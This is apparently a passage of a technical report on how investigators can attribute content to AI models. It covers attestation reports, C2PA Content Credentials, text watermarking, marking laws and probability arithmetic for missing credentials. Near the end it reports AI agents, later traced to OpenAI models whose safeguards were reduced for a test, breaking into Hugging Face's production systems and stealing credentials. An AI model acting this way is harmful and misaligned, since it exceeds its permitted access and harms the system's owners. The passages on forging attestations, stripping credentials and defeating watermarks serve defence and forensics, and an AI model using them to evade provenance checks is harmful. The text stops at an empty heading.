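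NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have watched requests on that server on November 8, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and took data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to the SGLang project.

A valid report from that server would have correctly listed the software NEAR AI had approved, but the attacker got in through that software. One of its administrative functions could update a model's weights while the server was running. Neither Miller nor NEAR AI reports that the attacker changed a model, but an operator could use such a function to swap the weights after start-up. The original measurements would not change, so a report would expose the swap only if the software also hashed the new weights.

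Dragos also found problems between the customer and the server. One service quietly forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace of other sellers, and one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A receipt that covers the input would expose these tokens, but an attestation report alone would not.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

Reproducible builds address the concern that the operator has hidden something in the program, but the large cloud providers are still far from offering them. According to the Ritual essay, Google publishes the signed firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source code. Microsoft has published the source code for a comparable layer in Azure, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress, though full reproducibility remains difficult.

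Reproducible builds also don't reveal mistakes in public code. NEAR AI's code and settings were public before the attack, and they showed that the password was missing.

Public logs of measurements help when investigators arrive late, since operators change their software often. If an operator logs every report and software change as it happens, an investigator can later see what the server was supposed to be running on a given day. NEAR AI, for example, records changes to its software configuration on a public blockchain. A forged report can be logged as easily as a genuine one, but the forger has to submit it at the time, so logs are most useful against an operator who did not expect to come under suspicion.

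Of these remedies, only proof of a machine's location is aimed directly at physical attacks. The Ritual essay illustrates the need for it with Google's published firmware, which anyone can run at home on a suitable Intel machine. The resulting report looks the same as one from a Google data center because nothing in it comes from Google.

Intel has designed a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the company that controls a server signs a statement about that particular processor. The essay calls it the most important near-term development, but says the tools have not shipped and AMD has announced no equivalent. A rival project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. Phala, which supports the project, says anyone can use it to confirm the location of every server, but according to the essay, only the human checks are working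 and the public register of hardware can't yet be searched. A visit also can't show that nobody moved or opened the machine later. The project plans continuous monitoring but has not deployed it.

The value of such a statement depends on who signs it, and a suspect's statement about its own building adds nothing. If an independent data center confirms that it houses the suspect's rented server and has kept the suspect away from the hardware, physical attacks become much less likely. The blockchain networks that rely on TEEs seem to have reached a similar conclusion. According to the essay, every one that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a server or began to do so.

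Outside audits have found serious flaws but missed others. The Trail of Bits audit led Meta to fix important problems before launch. Meta also added a random number to stop attackers from reusing old reports, but Sardar and colleagues' proof that relay attacks remain possible applies to this defense. Trail of Bits recommended a stronger design, in which the report covers a value derived from the entire handshake.

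Smaller companies have had less scrutiny. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI's and Phala's services run on, by zkSecurity in 2025. Volunteers and companies such as teemoon do most of the checking. Teemoon makes an app for NEAR AI's service and has reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions needed no password, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined in November. In four reviews, including one by Miller, volunteers overlooked a weakness in the encryption offered by Venice, a company that resells attested inference. The weakness could have let Venice's staff read the answers.

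An audit also covers only the version the auditor examined. Dragos's planted credentials complement audits by testing a running service, and OpenRouter is adapting the method for continuous use. The credentials can reveal that someone has read a prompt, but not which model answered it.

### How far a valid report should move an investigator

Suppose an operator claims that its server was running a particular model at a particular time, and that a valid report supports the claim. The investigator should ask how likely such a report would be if the claim were false:

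*odds after* = *odds before* × P(*valid report* | *claim true*) / P(*valid report* | *claim false*).

The table starts from even odds. All the probabilities are invented for illustration and assume that the report includes a hash of the weights.

| Operator | Chance of a valid report if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Probability of the claim after a valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
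| Honest, with no reason to lie | 95% | 1% | 99% |
| Suspect, renting a server from an independent data center | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Suspect, with its own machines and skilled staff | 95% | 50% | 66% |

If the operator is honest, a valid report should leave little doubt about what the server loaded. The remaining doubt comes from mistakes and intruders. An investigator can reduce it by checking the report again with current software, in case it passed only because of a flaw like the one in dcap-qvl, and by checking its date against known breaches. A report from the breached NEAR AI server on November 7, 2026, might be genuine even though an attacker may have been running code there.

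A valid attestation report deserves little weight when it supports the story of a suspect who operates and owns the machine. The suspect might present a report to show that their server was running a harmless model when a forged government letter appeared. More reports from the same processor would add little, but evidence from outside the suspect's control would help, such as a log entry that predates the letter or records from a data center with no stake in the outcome.

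A report that incriminates the operator is more convincing because the operator had no reason to forge it, but a rival might have had one. Anyone who has extracted a key from a processor can produce a report that names any weights and claim it came from the suspect's server. Before relying on such a report, an investigator needs purchase records, hosting contracts or a signed endorsement to establish whose processor signed it.

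## Content Credentials on AI-generated media and text

People who come across an AI-generated image may find a Content Credential in the file, a signed record of where the file came from and what has happened to it since. Most of them will never see an attestation report for the server that made the image. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, maintains the standard. Cameras and photo editors use it as well as AI services. The technical name for a credential is a manifest, which is different from the list of file hashes that a developer signs when releasing a model.

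### One image from creation to validation

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) illustrates version 2.4 of the standard with an invented company, Fabrikam. Suppose a user asks Fabrikam's image generator for a picture of a flooded street. The service makes the picture, then writes several assertions, which are statements about the file.

Every standard credential needs two kinds of assertion. One is a list of actions, which for a new AI image begins with "created" and gives the time, the software's name and a source type. The source type for purely AI-generated media is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". The other assertion, called a hard binding, contains a hash of the image, such as b71c (the hashes here are invented and shortened to four digits). This hash leaves out the part of the file where the credential will go, because a record can't contain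 its own hash.

The service can also record the prompt, any reference images and settings such as the random seed. Someone with the weights could then try to generate the picture again. Prompts may contain personal information, so C2PA tells services to get the user's consent before including them.

Next, the software hashes each assertion and lists the hashes in a claim. The assertion that contains b71c might itself hash to 40fe. The software signs the claim with a private key and attaches the matching certificate. It can also add a trusted timestamp and a statement from the certificate's issuer that it had not revoked the certificate at the time.

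If a forger changes one pixel, the image's hash no longer matches b71c, the hash recorded in the assertion. If the forger replaces b71c with the new hash, the assertion's own hash no longer matches 40fe, the value recorded in the claim. Replacing 40fe as well breaks the claim's signature, which the forger can't redo without the signing key.

A validator checks the signature, the hashes of the assertions and the hash of the image. It also traces the certificate to an issuer on the C2PA Trust List, and the timestamp to a separate list of issuers for timestamping services. The trust list matters because anyone can make a certificate with Fabrikam's name on it. C2PA (2025) says the list dates from January 2024 but was unofficial until the group opened its conformance program.

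To join the program, a company signs a legal agreement and provides evidence that its product follows the standard and meets security requirements. C2PA publishes a list of qualifying products. The certificate issuer also assesses how well each product protects its signing key and other parts of the process, and records a security level in the certificate. An investigator can give more weight to credentials from a well-protected product, although its security may have changed between when the issuer granted the certificate and when the product signed the picture.

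### Cropping the picture

If someone crops the picture and exports it again, its bytes change, which gives it a new hash, say 2e95. The validator's result then depends on the editing software.

| What the editing software does | What the new file contains | What a validator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the record | The original credential and a new one containing 2e95 | Valid, with a history showing AI generation and a later edit |
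| Drops the record | No credential | Nothing to check |
| Leaves the old record unchanged | The original credential containing b71c | Invalid, because the hashes don't match |

Software that supports the standard starts the new credential with the action "opened" and records the original picture as its parent. It then describes the edit and signs the result with its own key. If AI changed only part of a picture, the credential can mark which part. In C2PA's example, AI removed a tree from a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels.

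The new credential weakens the evidence about the AI model. According to the specification (C2PA, 2026), a validator can check the content binding only in the latest credential, called the active one. The uncropped picture is no longer in the file, so nobody can compute its hash again. Fabrikam's old signature still proves that Fabrikam signed statements about some picture with the hash b71c, but only the editing software's signature connects that picture to the cropped one.

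The editing software is supposed to validate the original credential before including it, and to record the result. Anyone checking the cropped picture has to trust that the software did this. An investigator who can find the original file can check its hash directly and compare the two pictures by eye.

Sometimes a picture includes an ingredient without a credential, such as an AI-generated background. The picture's signer may still declare that AI made the background. That declaration may be correct, but it is evidence from the person or program that used the background, not from the company that generated it.

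### Recovering a lost record

Social media platforms often resize pictures and drop the credential. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the credential in a searchable database, called a manifest repository, and use the picture to find it. There are two ways to find the copy, and both work only if someone stored it before the original was lost.

A watermark hides an identifier in the pixels, and software that can read the watermark uses the identifier to look up the credential. Software computes a perceptual fingerprint from a picture's visible features, without changing the picture. A simple fingerprint divides the picture into squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each that isn't. For example, four squares with brightness values of 200, 40, 90 and 170 have an average of 125, so the fingerprint is 1001. Re-exporting the picture might change the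 values to 196, 44, 93 and 168, with an average of 125.25. The fingerprint would still be 1001, whereas an ordinary hash would change completely. Practical fingerprints use far more detail.

Two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any credential found by matching fingerprints. Even a correct match doesn't restore the original proof, because the re-exported file still doesn't match the hash in the recovered credential. The link between the file and the credential depends on the watermark or fingerprint.

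A watermark can also contradict a credential. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) presents files whose valid credentials attribute them to a human while their pixels carry an AI watermark. The two checks are independent, so an investigator should run both. If the results disagree, someone may have replaced an accurate record with a misleading signed one.

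### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential whose certificate is on the trust list proves that the certificate holder signed these statements about these bytes, but not that the statements are true. C2PA says the same of its standard, which tests whether a record is well formed, untampered with and signed by a trusted party.

The signer may not have made every statement in a credential, because C2PA's definition of an assertion includes information the software gathered when it created the credential. The creation time in the list of actions is only the signer's statement, unlike a trusted timestamp.

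*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the summary of an independent technical study, recommends against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses, including journalism and legal evidence. This seems right for a credential offered as proof that a scene happened. A credential in which an AI company says its own product made an image is more convincing, because someone spreading a fake would usually want to hide that, but it does not necessarily identify the model.

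### Whether a credential names the model

Version 2.4 of the standard has an optional assertion for disclosing the AI model. A service that includes it must state the model's type. The model's name and unique identifier are optional, but C2PA says services should provide them when they have the information. Google (2026) follows the same rules in its published code for the assertion.

The mandatory type reveals very little about the model, because thousands of models could have the same type. One of C2PA's examples is "diffusion", a technique that many image generators use. Google's examples are ONNX, a file format for models, and Flax, a software library.

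A name and identifier would narrow down which model was used, but wouldn't prove it. In C2PA's example, the identifier is a web address, and the company that owns the address can change which model it points to. The standard allows custom assertions, so a service could add a hash of the weights, which an investigator could compare with the developer's signed list. Without attestation, though, the hash would only be the service's signed claim about which weights it used.

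AI companies' descriptions of their credentials are less specific than the standard permits. Anthropic began attaching credentials to supported files in 2026. According to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the credentials record that a file was "made or processed with Claude". Microsoft describes the credentials on Office files from its Copilot assistant as a record that AI generated the file. Neither company mentions a model version or a hash of the weights.

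Another problem is that Anthropic's wording covers both making a file and processing one. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could have Claude convert it to another format, then point to the valid credential as a sign that AI was involved. The credential would be accurate, but a viewer would need the earlier version of the photograph to know what Claude had done.

### A camera that signed an AI image

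In August 2025, Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera, which would then sign their pictures. Nikon presented the feature as a way to protect people from falsified images.

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could sign pictures it hadn't taken. The flaw was in its multiple exposure mode, which combines several exposures into one image. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack first got the camera to sign a picture from a camera without a certificate. Horshack then converted an AI image of a pug flying an airplane to Nikon's raw file format and used the same mode to get it signed. This produced an exact digital copy of the AI image with a valid credential from a real camera.

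The signature correctly showed that a certified Nikon camera had signed the file, and nobody had stolen a key or broken any cryptography. But the camera's software had failed to ensure that the picture came through the lens. The valid signature would have given an investigator a reason to stop looking for the AI model behind the image.

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Later that month it emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Credentials on existing photographs were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied to authentic photographs too, and their owners could not restore the credentials.

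After a key theft, trusted timestamps can identify pictures signed before the theft, but they could not help here because the flaw had been present since the feature's launch. Nikon could not tell from the signatures which pictures were genuine, so revoking all the certificates was the safer choice.

But revocation works only if validators check for it. PetaPixel reported that available validators did not check by default and still accepted the pug image. When Horshack forced the check, the image failed. Horshack then asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to turn the check on by default. Cameras with certificates could also keep signing new pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud.

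The same file could therefore pass with one validator setting and fail with another. Anyone presenting a validation result as evidence needs to record the date, the software and its settings. If validation fails because a credential was revoked, the picture may still be real, but the credential no longer helps to establish that.

### Three layers of marking in Microsoft 365

A text document is harder to mark than an image because people keep editing it and copying parts of it elsewhere. The C2PA standard has supported credentials in plain text files since version 2.3, but retyping or rewriting the text still separates it from its credentials. Microsoft uses three kinds of marking for AI text in Word, Excel and PowerPoint (Microsoft, 2026, updated December 1).

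A file that Copilot creates can have a Content Credential, but the credential may be lost when people edit the file, because C2PA doesn't yet support editing and co-authoring in Office.

The second, the Office provenance marker, is an identifier stored in the file's metadata and designed to survive editing. Microsoft's account of when Office adds it is ambiguous. Microsoft says in one place that Office adds it when someone creates or edits a file in a version of Office with AI features, and in another that it indicates that AI helped with some of the content or with the file itself. The marker is therefore not proof that AI wrote any particular sentence.

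Microsoft doesn't describe the marker as signed. An Office file is a zip archive that anyone can open and change, so someone could probably delete the marker or copy it into an unrelated document.

The third is a watermark in the text, which the underlying AI model adds as it writes. Checking for it requires the model provider's detection tool, so it is the only one of the three likely to point to the company behind the model and not just to Microsoft.

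### How Claude's text watermark works

Anthropic announced a watermark of this kind on August 14, 2026, to comply with the EU's AI Act. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. The watermark changes how the software makes random choices between suitable words, and it adds no hidden characters.

In a simplified version with only one round, suppose the model is about to describe the weather and gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50 percent chance each. The software draws two candidates at random using those chances. A secret key, combined with the previous few words, gives each possible word a score of 0 or 1. The software picks the candidate with the higher score, or either one if they tie.

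The scores change with the preceding words, so neither "overcast" nor "grey" has an advantage over a whole text. But the chosen words score 1 more often than they would by chance. Half the time both candidates are the same word, and it has a 1/2 chance of scoring 1. The other half of the time they differ, and there is a 3/4 chance that at least one of them scores 1. The average score is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.625,

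compared with 0.5 for text written without the key.

After 16 such choices, a watermarked text would score 10 on average and an ordinary text 8. A score of 10 is weak evidence of a watermark, because an ordinary text would reach it by chance more than a fifth of the time. After 400 choices, the averages would be 250 and 200, and fewer than one in a million ordinary texts would reach 250. The full method runs more rounds and gets a stronger signal from each word, but it still needs a reasonably long text.

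If the model is almost certain of the next word, both candidates will nearly always be the same, in which case the key makes no difference. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and code therefore contain less of the watermark than other writing.

This also gives the watermark one advantage over a signed receipt. If a user pasted in a finished letter and asked the model to repeat it, the receipt could still be valid, but the letter would have little or no watermark because copying involves almost no choices. A translation can have a strong watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation.

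Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarking for current models and for several released before the announcement, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely word, so the watermark key has no random choice to determine.

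The watermark can't identify a user, and Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text. That estimate doesn't show which Claude model was used or whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

### Weaker evidence that travels further

Suppose a forger uses Copilot to create a fake government letter as a Word file, and the underlying model adds a watermark. The table shows what happens to the three markings as the letter changes hands.

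| What happens to the letter | Content Credential | Office marker | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot creates the file | Present | Present | Present |
| Someone edits a few words in Word | May be lost | Present | Probably detectable |
| Someone pastes the text into a web page | Lost | Lost | Probably detectable |
| Someone prints the page and another person retypes it exactly | Lost | Lost | Probably detectable |
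| Someone rewrites every sentence in new words | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The watermark is the most likely to survive copying because it consists of the words themselves. A signature breaks if a single character changes, but it is better evidence for the same reason: it fixes the exact text. A trusted timestamp can also date it. If someone changed "will not attack" to "will attack" in a letter and left the rest alone, the watermark would give much the same result.

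Outsiders also can't check a watermark the way they can check a signature, because detecting it requires the secret key. Anthropic has opened its detector to selected groups, including regulators, police forces, journalists and independent researchers. They submit a text and get a result, so a defendant who disputed that result would have to rely on Anthropic's detector to test it. If the key leaked, a forger could choose high-scoring words by hand to make a text look like Claude's work.

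A positive result on a long letter is still a good lead. An investigator could use it to ask the provider for its records, if it has kept any. A file's credential, which anyone can check with Anthropic's free Content Checker, would give a more definite answer, but it is much less likely to reach the investigator.

### People whom a credential can expose

The provenance records that investigators use to trace forgeries can also help governments identify journalists. The human rights group WITNESS, which supports Content Credentials in general, warned early on about the risk to activists and citizen journalists who need to stay anonymous. It raised this risk as co-chair of C2PA's task force on threats and harms (WITNESS, 2022).

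WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, develops the warning in seven scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several at length. In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software. The software adds her account details to every file she exports, through an optional identity extension switched on by default. She later sends a clip of a labor dispute to a press freedom group, believing she is anonymous, but the file contains her name.

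In another scenario, a human rights organization leaves its name out of footage from a war zone but signs it with the same unusual software it uses for its public videos, and a government identifies the organization by comparing the two. WITNESS also warns that checking a credential can expose the viewer, because the validator may contact an outside server that logs who looked at which file.

Privacy is one of the C2PA specification's design goals, and C2PA's approach is partly that users should have control. The basic standard can identify a signer as a piece of hardware or software without naming the person using it. It also lets later software redact an assertion that reveals too much. The record then shows that something is missing, and the rest can still be verified. C2PA acknowledges that web links to credentials stored elsewhere could make a validator "phone home", so it recommends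 looking them up but doesn't require it.

Redacting her name would help the filmmaker only if she knew it was in the file. It wouldn't help the human rights organization, whose choice of software revealed its identity. The standard can't prevent a software company from choosing a bad default, and according to WITNESS it doesn't prohibit a government from requiring journalists to identify themselves in their credentials.

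Deleting the whole credential to protect privacy also deletes the evidence that the footage is authentic. It may not protect privacy if the editing software has stored a copy of the credential in a repository, because someone could use a fingerprint of the footage to find that copy. C2PA leaves privacy policies to whoever runs each repository.

Better cryptography can fix some of this. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who documents abuses and wants to prove an affiliation with a news agency without revealing their identity, even to the agency. Paquin describes methods, ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity, that would let an audience trust the footage while preventing a court from obtaining the photographer's name through the agency.

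The conflict is less severe for AI-generated files, because a credential can identify the model without identifying the user. Anthropic's credentials and watermarks contain no information about the user or the conversation. This protects both a customer who used Claude to translate a sensitive document and someone who used it to forge a letter.

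## What a missing credential shows

Suppose a faked photograph of a flooded street has no Content Credential, and the company under suspicion says its image generator attaches one to every picture. The missing credential is some evidence in the company's favor. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the generator actually attaches credentials and how often they survive.

### The arithmetic of absence

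Let *c* be the share of a service's outputs that leave with a credential, and *s* the share of those credentials that survive until someone inspects the file. If the service made the picture, an investigator finds a credential with probability *cs* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *cs*. If the picture came from somewhere else, and other content never carries this service's credential, the investigator is certain to find nothing. The ratio of the two chances gives the effect of absence:

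*odds after* = *odds before* × (1 − *cs*).

The table starts from even odds that the service was the source.

| Share of outputs with a credential (*c*) | Share of credentials that survive (*s*) | Factor (1 − *cs*) | Probability that the service was the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |

In the first row, 90 of every 100 pictures leave the service with a credential, but only 9 still have it when someone looks. The other 91 look like pictures from anywhere else, so a missing credential barely lowers the probability that a picture came from the service. In the last row, a missing credential almost rules out the service. It is strong evidence only when both shares are high. Cutting the odds to a twentieth requires *cs* to be 0.95, which is impossible if either share is below 95 percent.

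How strongly a credential's presence counts as evidence depends mostly on *f*, the share of other content that carries the service's credential because someone forged or misapplied it. Finding a credential multiplies the odds by *cs*/*f*. With the weak scheme in the first row and an *f* of one in 10,000, the factor is 0.09/0.0001 = 900, which raises a 50 percent probability to 99.9 percent. The scheme can therefore provide strong evidence when a credential is present, even though a missing one provides almost none.

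But if *f* were one in 50, the factor would be only 4.5 and the probability 82 percent. The Nikon camera that signed an AI image shows that *f* is not zero, and *f* is likely to be higher for a picture that someone had a reason to plant.

An investigator should also avoid counting the missing credential twice. If the even starting odds came from experience with earlier disputed pictures, nearly all of which also lacked a credential, those odds already reflect its absence.

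### Forgers are not average users

Most people who generate a picture have no reason to remove its credential, but a forger does, and can remove it by taking a screenshot. Microsoft lists other ways that Office files can lose their markings, including converting a file to another format and saving it in an app that doesn't preserve the metadata.

This makes a service's average credential rate a poor guide to a suspicious file. Suppose that 95 percent of a service's users do nothing to evade marking, and that 90 percent of their pictures still have a credential when inspected. The other 5 percent always remove it. Over all users, *cs* is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so a missing credential seems to lower a 50 percent chance that the picture came from the service to about 13 percent.

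If the file is a forged government document, and nine in ten of the people who would use the service to make one would remove the credential, then *cs* for that group is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The factor is 0.91 and the probability is 48 percent, as in the weakest scheme in the table. The company's argument would therefore fail even if its figures were accurate.

Averages are more useful when nobody was trying to hide anything. Suppose a magazine wants to know whether a freelancer carelessly submitted an AI illustration. If a careless freelancer would have sent the file straight from a service that marks nearly everything, a missing credential is good evidence that the service didn't make it. For deliberate forgery, the investigator needs the values of *c* and *s* among forgers, which nobody can measure directly because the most successful forgers never appear in the data.

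### What the platform tests measured

Even for ordinary users, the published tests do not measure *c* and *s* separately. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* comes closest. In early 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content, and counted the labels.

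The table applies the formula to its results, replacing *cs* with the share of posts labeled. It assumes that a picture is equally likely to come from these tools or to be a genuine photograph, and that the platform would never label a genuine photograph as AI.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labeled | Factor when the label is missing | Probability that the picture came from these tools |
|---|---|---|---|
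| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 0.33 | 25% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 0.50 | 33% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 0.86 | 46% |

These figures are better than those from Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, when it published 516 posts and the platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent, and TikTok labeled only videos from its own tool. Every platform except Instagram had improved by the second audit, but even the best score leaves a one-in-four chance that an unlabeled picture came from one of the three companies' tools.

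LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at 67 percent but missed different posts, as IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the vocabulary that many AI tools use to declare synthetic images. OpenAI and Google put that declaration inside a Content Credential, while Meta AI puts it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read only credentials, so it labeled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex credential, so it missed only Google's posts.

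If an investigator knows that a picture came from one of these three companies, a missing label can therefore be much more informative than the averages suggest. It would point to Meta on LinkedIn and to Google on Pinterest, because each platform couldn't read that company's marking. This inference assumes that someone uploaded the original file, and it could change as soon as the platform updated its software. Indicator found that the result also depended on how the content was made and which device uploaded it.

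Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its AI website, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. In that case *c* is zero and the factor is exactly 1, so a missing credential, as opposed to a missing label, would not be evidence for or against the use of Meta AI.

A post can also have a credential but no visible label, or a label but no credential. Andy Parsons, an Adobe executive who works on the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read credentials for internal purposes without showing users anything. Makeinfluence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a marketing company's guide, reports that most major platforms use a credential to apply their own label and then strip it from the file. If so, *s* for a picture downloaded from such a platform is close to zero, even when the platform labels two-thirds of AI posts, so an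 investigator should look at the original post as well as the downloaded copy.

For watermarks, the factor also depends on *d*, the share of surviving marks that the company's detector recognizes, and becomes 1 − *csd*. For the nearly perfect scheme, with *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.99, a detector that recognizes only 80 percent of surviving marks raises the probability after a negative result from 1 percent to 17 percent.

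Detectors seem to miss a good deal. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a census that Indicator and WITNESS conducted in August 2026. Of 13 companies that generate images, video or audio, seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among the companies with a detector, only one had a tool that recognized all of the test images from its own generator. When a company has no detector, outsiders can't tell a missing watermark from one they can't read.

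### What the marking laws require

Since August 2026, laws in Europe and California have required many AI companies to mark their output, which should raise *c*. The two laws cover different content, and the EU gave existing systems longer to comply.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect the content as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Marking and labelling of AI-generated content*, the technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, with allowance for cost and the state of the art. The mark must show that AI produced the content but need not identify the model.

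Article 50(4) requires the people and organizations that use these systems to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Both duties began on August 2, 2026. An amendment adopted in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*.

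The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, sets out how to comply with the Act. It generally asks providers to use several layers of marking, so that one can survive if another is lost. It explains that signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act, but gives companies a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. By August, 82 signatories had agreed to the code's section on marking and detection.

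California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on August 2, after the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed it from January. (The office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, gives the date as August 1.) The law covers companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users or visitors. These companies must mark images, video and audio but not text, so the requirement doesn't cover a forged letter that is only text.

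For the media it covers, California requires more than the EU. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the hidden disclosure must contain, where feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. A version number could narrow down the model more than the credentials Anthropic and Microsoft describe, though the provider chooses what counts as a new version. Each provider must also offer a free tool that checks whether its own system made or altered a file. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day of noncompliance is a separate violation.

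The law has two more phases. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms will have to let users inspect provenance information, and sites that offer AI models for download will have separate duties. The second phase, in 2028, covers makers of cameras and other recording devices. Senate Bill 1000 would remove the threshold of a million users and replace the detection tool with a revised one, but the state Assembly had not yet voted on it as of August 10. If enacted, the bill would take effect immediately, so anyone applying the law to a particular file needs to check which version was in force when the file was made.

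### How a duty changes the inference

A duty on generators raises *c*, but the factor can't fall below 1 − *s* even when *c* is 1. If only 10 percent of credentials survive, doubling *c* from 0.5 to 1 lowers the factor from 0.95 to 0.90. If 90 percent survive, the same change lowers it from 0.55 to 0.10. California's duties on platforms may therefore matter more for this purpose than its duties on AI companies, if platforms respond by keeping credentials in the files they pass on.

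Setting *c* to 1 on the day a law takes effect would also be a mistake. In August, more than half of the companies in Indicator's census did not appear to offer the detection tools the new rules required, and some may have been just as late with their marking.

The date and the kind of file can change the conclusion. An unmarked picture made on November 20, 2026, by a system that was on sale in Europe in July broke no EU marking rule, because the extension was still running. On December 3, the law would have required the same system to mark the picture. In California, a service with 900,000 monthly users has no duty to mark anything.

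Even when the law clearly applied, a missing mark may not show who violated it. Suppose investigators find a picture from September 2026 in the account records of a service with three million monthly users, but the copy in circulation contains no hidden disclosure. The disclosure could be missing for several reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
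|---|---|
| The provider's software never added the disclosure | Other pictures the service made that day don't have it either |
| A company that licensed the system disabled the disclosure | Pictures from the provider's own site have it, but the licensee's don't |
| Editing software or a platform removed it | The user's original file still has it, and ordinary use of the same software removes it |
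| The user removed it on purpose | The original has it, and the user's device contains a removal tool or a screenshot |

The provider would be at fault in the first case. In the second, its license would have had to require that the disclosure stay in place. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the scope of the act, which also requires a provider that learns of such a change to revoke the license within 96 hours. A provider that didn't know of the change may not have broken any rule. In the last two cases the provider may have complied fully, because California requires the disclosure to be extremely hard to remove only where that is technically feasible.

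If investigators don't already know which service made the picture, they can conclude even less from a missing credential. The picture could have come from a covered company that broke the law, from a service too small to be covered, or from a downloaded model, which leaves no record unless whoever runs it adds one. If more large companies complied, the first explanation would become less likely and the other two more likely.

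### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a victim of AI agents had plenty of evidence about what the agents did but none about which model they ran on. The model became known soon afterwards, so the case offers a way to test what the different mechanisms would have added.

AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, and the company announced this on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They thought the agent software looked like a tool for security research, but they did not know which language model it used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind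 internal breach* reported that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack or said what kind of model was involved.

The lack of a credential could not help identify the model, because most of the log consisted of commands and other actions on servers, not media files or documents. This made *c* effectively zero for every model Hugging Face suspected, so the factor was 1 and the odds did not change.

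On July 21, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", had been responsible during an internal test. A week later it added that the second model was an internal research prototype never meant for release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to this prototype.

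The developer was running its own models with safeguards deliberately reduced for the test. Hugging Face had suggested that someone had either tricked a public service into misbehaving or downloaded a model to run without restrictions, but neither explanation was quite right. A likelihood ratio can only shift probability among the explanations an investigator has thought of, and a secret model inside an AI company is easy to overlook.

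### How the two investigations met

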